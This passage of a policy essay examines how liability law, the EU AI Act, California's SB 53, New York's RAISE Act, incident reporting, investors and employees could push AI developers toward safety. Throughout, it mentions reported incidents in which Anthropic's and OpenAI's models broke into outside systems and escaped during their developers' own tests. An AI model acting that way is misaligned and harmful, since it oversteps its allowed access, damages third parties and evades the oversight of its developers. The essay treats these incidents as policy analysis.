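Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer could train its system never to lie to trial volunteers but leave it just as willing to deceive its supervisors about other things. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* suggests basing punitive damages largely on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

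Large awards could discourage developers from looking for near misses. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by reviewing its own test records, and the victims it reached hadn't noticed them. If a court had then ordered it to pay $100 million for the danger the break-ins revealed, other developers would have had a good reason not to check. Ramakrishnan sees this as a problem with liability in general. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but concludes that independent experts or officials also need legal power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

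Weil also suggests making developers buy insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers would then pay for some of the risk in advance, if insurers were willing to cover it.

### Should the developer or the user pay?

When a business's use of an AI model hurts a stranger, a court could hold either the business or the developer responsible. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares these two rules in a formal model. A professional, such as an architect, asks an AI system whether a profitable but risky plan is safe. A reliable system is always right, while an unreliable one is right half the time. The professional can pay to check the answer but may miss a problem. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but the professional can't see how much the developer has spent.

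Suppose a system is reliable 90% of the time, half of its unreliable answers are wrong, and checking exposes 60% of the unreliable answers. Then 5% of all its answers are wrong, and checking catches 3 percentage points of those, leaving 2% of all answers wrong and undetected. If the system becomes reliable 99% of the time, only 0.5% of its answers are wrong, and checking catches 0.3 percentage points of those.

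A professional who is liable has the right incentives to check the system's answer and to decide whether to go ahead. Making the developer liable instead gives it a reason to improve the system's reliability, but leaves the professional with less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the professional should be liable only when checking is essential, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is good enough that checking adds little.

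One less intuitive result is that the developer may invest less in accuracy when professionals get better at checking. Another is that holding the developer liable can make professionals less willing to use AI, because they know they would then have little reason to check its answers and a bad outcome would still damage their own reputations.

The model fits an insurer whose AI tool wrongly refuses a treatment. It fits a scammer badly, because he isn't trying to avoid harm. It also doesn't fit an AI system that escapes during its developer's own tests, because no customer is there to check it. Since users' care wouldn't prevent the harm in the last two cases, the argument for holding the developer liable is stronger.

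### What regulators can do now

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The EU's AI Act gives them stronger powers over the largest developers than the leading American state laws do.

| Law | Status | Maximum fine | Reports of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | To the European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay |
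| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | To the state within 72 hours |

Both state laws make developers disclose how they guard against catastrophic misuse of their models. But a $1 million fine alone can't deter a company of Anthropic's size, which takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

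The EU's maximum fine depends on the previous year's sales, so it rises quickly for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's published figures imply revenue of less than $7 billion in 2025, which would limit a fine in 2026 to about $200 million. If its revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the limit in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

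By comparison, Anthropic's five largest customers bring in an average of nearly $3 billion a year each at the third-quarter rate. If running the models for them costs half of that, losing one would cut Anthropic's profit by a little over $1.4 billion a year. The maximum fine would therefore cost about as much as losing one of these customers for a year. Losing 5% of its revenue for three years would cost Anthropic about $5 billion, more than three times the fine.

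But customers may not leave after a failure that hurts only third parties, and then even a fine well below the maximum could be the largest penalty the developer faces. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, which could cost the developer much more. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue there would lose annual sales worth nearly seven times the maximum fine.

The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information over their models' break-ins, a first step that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent them because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. As of 6 December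 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company over the break-ins.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

It's unclear whether the Act covers the break-ins, because it exempts research and both companies' models were being tested when they broke in. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers will not cover some of the most dangerous work developers do.

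### What lawsuits and investigations reveal

Legal action can also strengthen reputational discipline. *Reputation Through Litigation* (Shapira, 2016) argues that customers and investors often react too much or too little to bad news because they don't know what caused it. Lawsuits and official investigations can reveal what managers knew, when they knew it and whether they could have prevented the harm. Customers can then revise their opinion of the company.

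Customers mostly act to protect themselves, so their response to an incident depends on what they learn about its cause. *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law* (Shapira, 2014) argues that a mistake by one junior employee damages a company's reputation less than evidence of deep-rooted problems, which are more likely to recur. For example, if an AI agent attacked a third party because a contractor had misconfigured one test machine, other customers would have little to fear. If managers had ignored repeated warnings that their agents were escaping, every customer using those agents would have reason to worry.

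A lawsuit against OpenAI shows the kind of detail that lawsuits can make public. Adam Raine's family sued the company after the teenager died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. As Ramakrishnan recounts, they also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model a day before Google's. OpenAI denied being careless and said it had tested the model thoroughly. If a court found the allegation true, it would matter to business customers too, because they rely on the same company's testing.

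Under strict liability, victims can win without proving carelessness, so they have less reason to search for evidence of it. Ramakrishnan doubts that much information would be lost, because evidence of serious misconduct can still increase the damages. Settlements are probably a bigger obstacle to the public learning about misconduct. Shapira criticises the US financial regulator, the SEC, for accepting larger payments from companies in return for keeping damaging information from the public. An AI developer would often have good reason to pay more to keep such information private.

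#### Larger fines can raise or lower the reputational loss

*On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* (Iacobucci, 2014) shows that what customers learn from a firm's misconduct depends on the fine for it. In an invented example based on the paper's model, obeying a safety rule costs a careful firm 50 and a careless firm 100. Later, a firm earns 200 if customers know it is careful, 160 if they know it is careless, and 180 if they can't tell.

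| Expected fine | What the firms do | What customers learn | Reputational loss from breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both break the rule | Nothing | At most 20 |
| 45 | Only the careful firm obeys | Which firm is which | 40 |
| 90 | Both obey | Nothing | At most 20 |

The middle fine produces the largest reputational loss because it lets customers tell the two firms apart. The highest fine prevents all the misconduct, but customers can no longer tell which firm would behave well without it. Iacobucci argues that revealing this can be valuable in itself. Safety plans required by state law may similarly reveal little, because careful and careless developers can both publish one easily.

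His model assumes that the firm wrongs someone who deals with it directly. When only strangers get hurt, customers may not care about the differences between firms, and then the fine has to provide all the deterrence.

#### Does a conviction add anything?

US prosecutors often let a company avoid conviction if it admits the facts, pays a penalty and makes reforms. Critics say this spares the company's reputation. Alexander and Arlen, in *Does Conviction Matter?*, argue that conviction by itself makes no difference to reputation, because a guilty plea and a settlement without conviction can reveal the same facts. The company's trading partners should care about whether the crime hurt people like them, how good its internal controls were, whether managers took part and what it has fixed since.

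This seems to conflict with the behaviour of Arthur Andersen's clients, most of whom stayed until prosecutors indicted the firm. By then, however, they also had to worry about whether it would survive. If Alexander and Arlen are right, a formal EU decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would damage the company's reputation mainly through the facts it revealed. A fine that revealed no new facts might hardly affect sales, while a ban on selling a model would force European customers to stop using it.

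#### What incident reports could do

Incident reports could give customers facts sooner than a court case, which can take years. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that AI developers and users report harmful events, much as people in medicine and aviation have done for decades. They would start by requiring reports of only a few kinds of very serious incident and keep other reports voluntary, because broad requirements can discourage participation or overwhelm officials with poor information.

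Existing laws do more to inform regulators than customers. California keeps individual incident reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so customers won't be able to tell which developer had a problem. The state also defines incidents narrowly, mostly requiring a death or injury except in some cases that reveal a greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that only exposes data may therefore not count.

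Publishing every report under the developer's name would help customers compare suppliers, but it would also give developers more reason to hide borderline cases or not look for them. One compromise would be to name the developer after serious harm and keep near-miss reports confidential. Customers would still judge developers mostly by failures that had already hurt someone.

### Investors

Investors can punish a developer for harm to strangers even if no customer leaves, because they share the cost of fines, lawsuits and tighter regulation. Their reaction therefore depends partly on the law. If a developer faces no penalty for helping a criminal, an investor who cares only about the developer's profit has no more reason to object than a customer does.

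Large pension funds have another reason to care about safety, because they own shares in almost every big company. A pandemic would cost them far more than they could gain from one developer's savings on safety. But each fund owns only a small part of the developer, and pressing the company for changes takes time and money while most of the benefit goes to others.

Anthropic's share offering provides little evidence that investors are pressing for safety. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others against it. The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping, in February, its promise to pause development under certain conditions regardless of what its rivals did. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement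 calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic's shares still opened 34% above the offering price. The statement may have had an effect anyway, since the shares had no public price before it and might have opened higher without it. Buyers had also read a prospectus that warned of AI catastrophes, so they may already have taken the danger into account. Most of the signers don't buy from Anthropic or invest in it, so they could affect its income only by persuading people who do.

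Selling shares to the public may still change Anthropic's incentives. A listed company that misleads investors about an important safety failure can face a fraud case, even if the failure hurt only people who had no dealings with the company. Companies have suffered much larger reputational losses after deceiving investors than after polluting. The risk of a fraud case is greatest for developers that make specific claims about their safety, though it also gives their lawyers a reason to make those claims vaguer.

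### Employees

Employees know about weak safeguards and near misses that customers never hear of, and some of them care about harm to strangers for its own sake. They are also hard to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a protest against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, though no customer had forced it to. But it dropped the promise in 2025.

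Employees don't always use their power for safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Their threat worked because almost everyone joined in, and it weakened the board that was supposed to oversee him.

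The resignations of 2026 were on a much smaller scale. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said, speaking for himself and not the company, that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

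By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Business customers didn't visibly react to either resignation, since neither company's share of US businesses fell in October. Neither company has published figures that would show whether hiring or keeping researchers became harder. A useful test would compare how many candidates accepted job offers before and after September, counting safety researchers separately from other staff.

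The effect on policy is also uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that many employees doubted the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Staff concerns may have contributed, but both companies also had their models' break-ins and a possible EU investigation to worry about.

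Resignations can weaken the pressure from inside a company. If the most cautious tenth of a safety team resigns, the company may lose the people most likely to object to the next risky release. In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio nevertheless urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. His advice would work best if enough people followed it to slow the companies down, and worst if only a few left and less cautious people took their jobs.

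Staff can also report a danger without resigning. California's law protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, which makes it harder for a developer to keep a near miss secret. But many AI employees own shares in their company, so a public scandal could cost them a lot of money. Once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares freely, they will be able to speak out or leave with less of their own money at risk.
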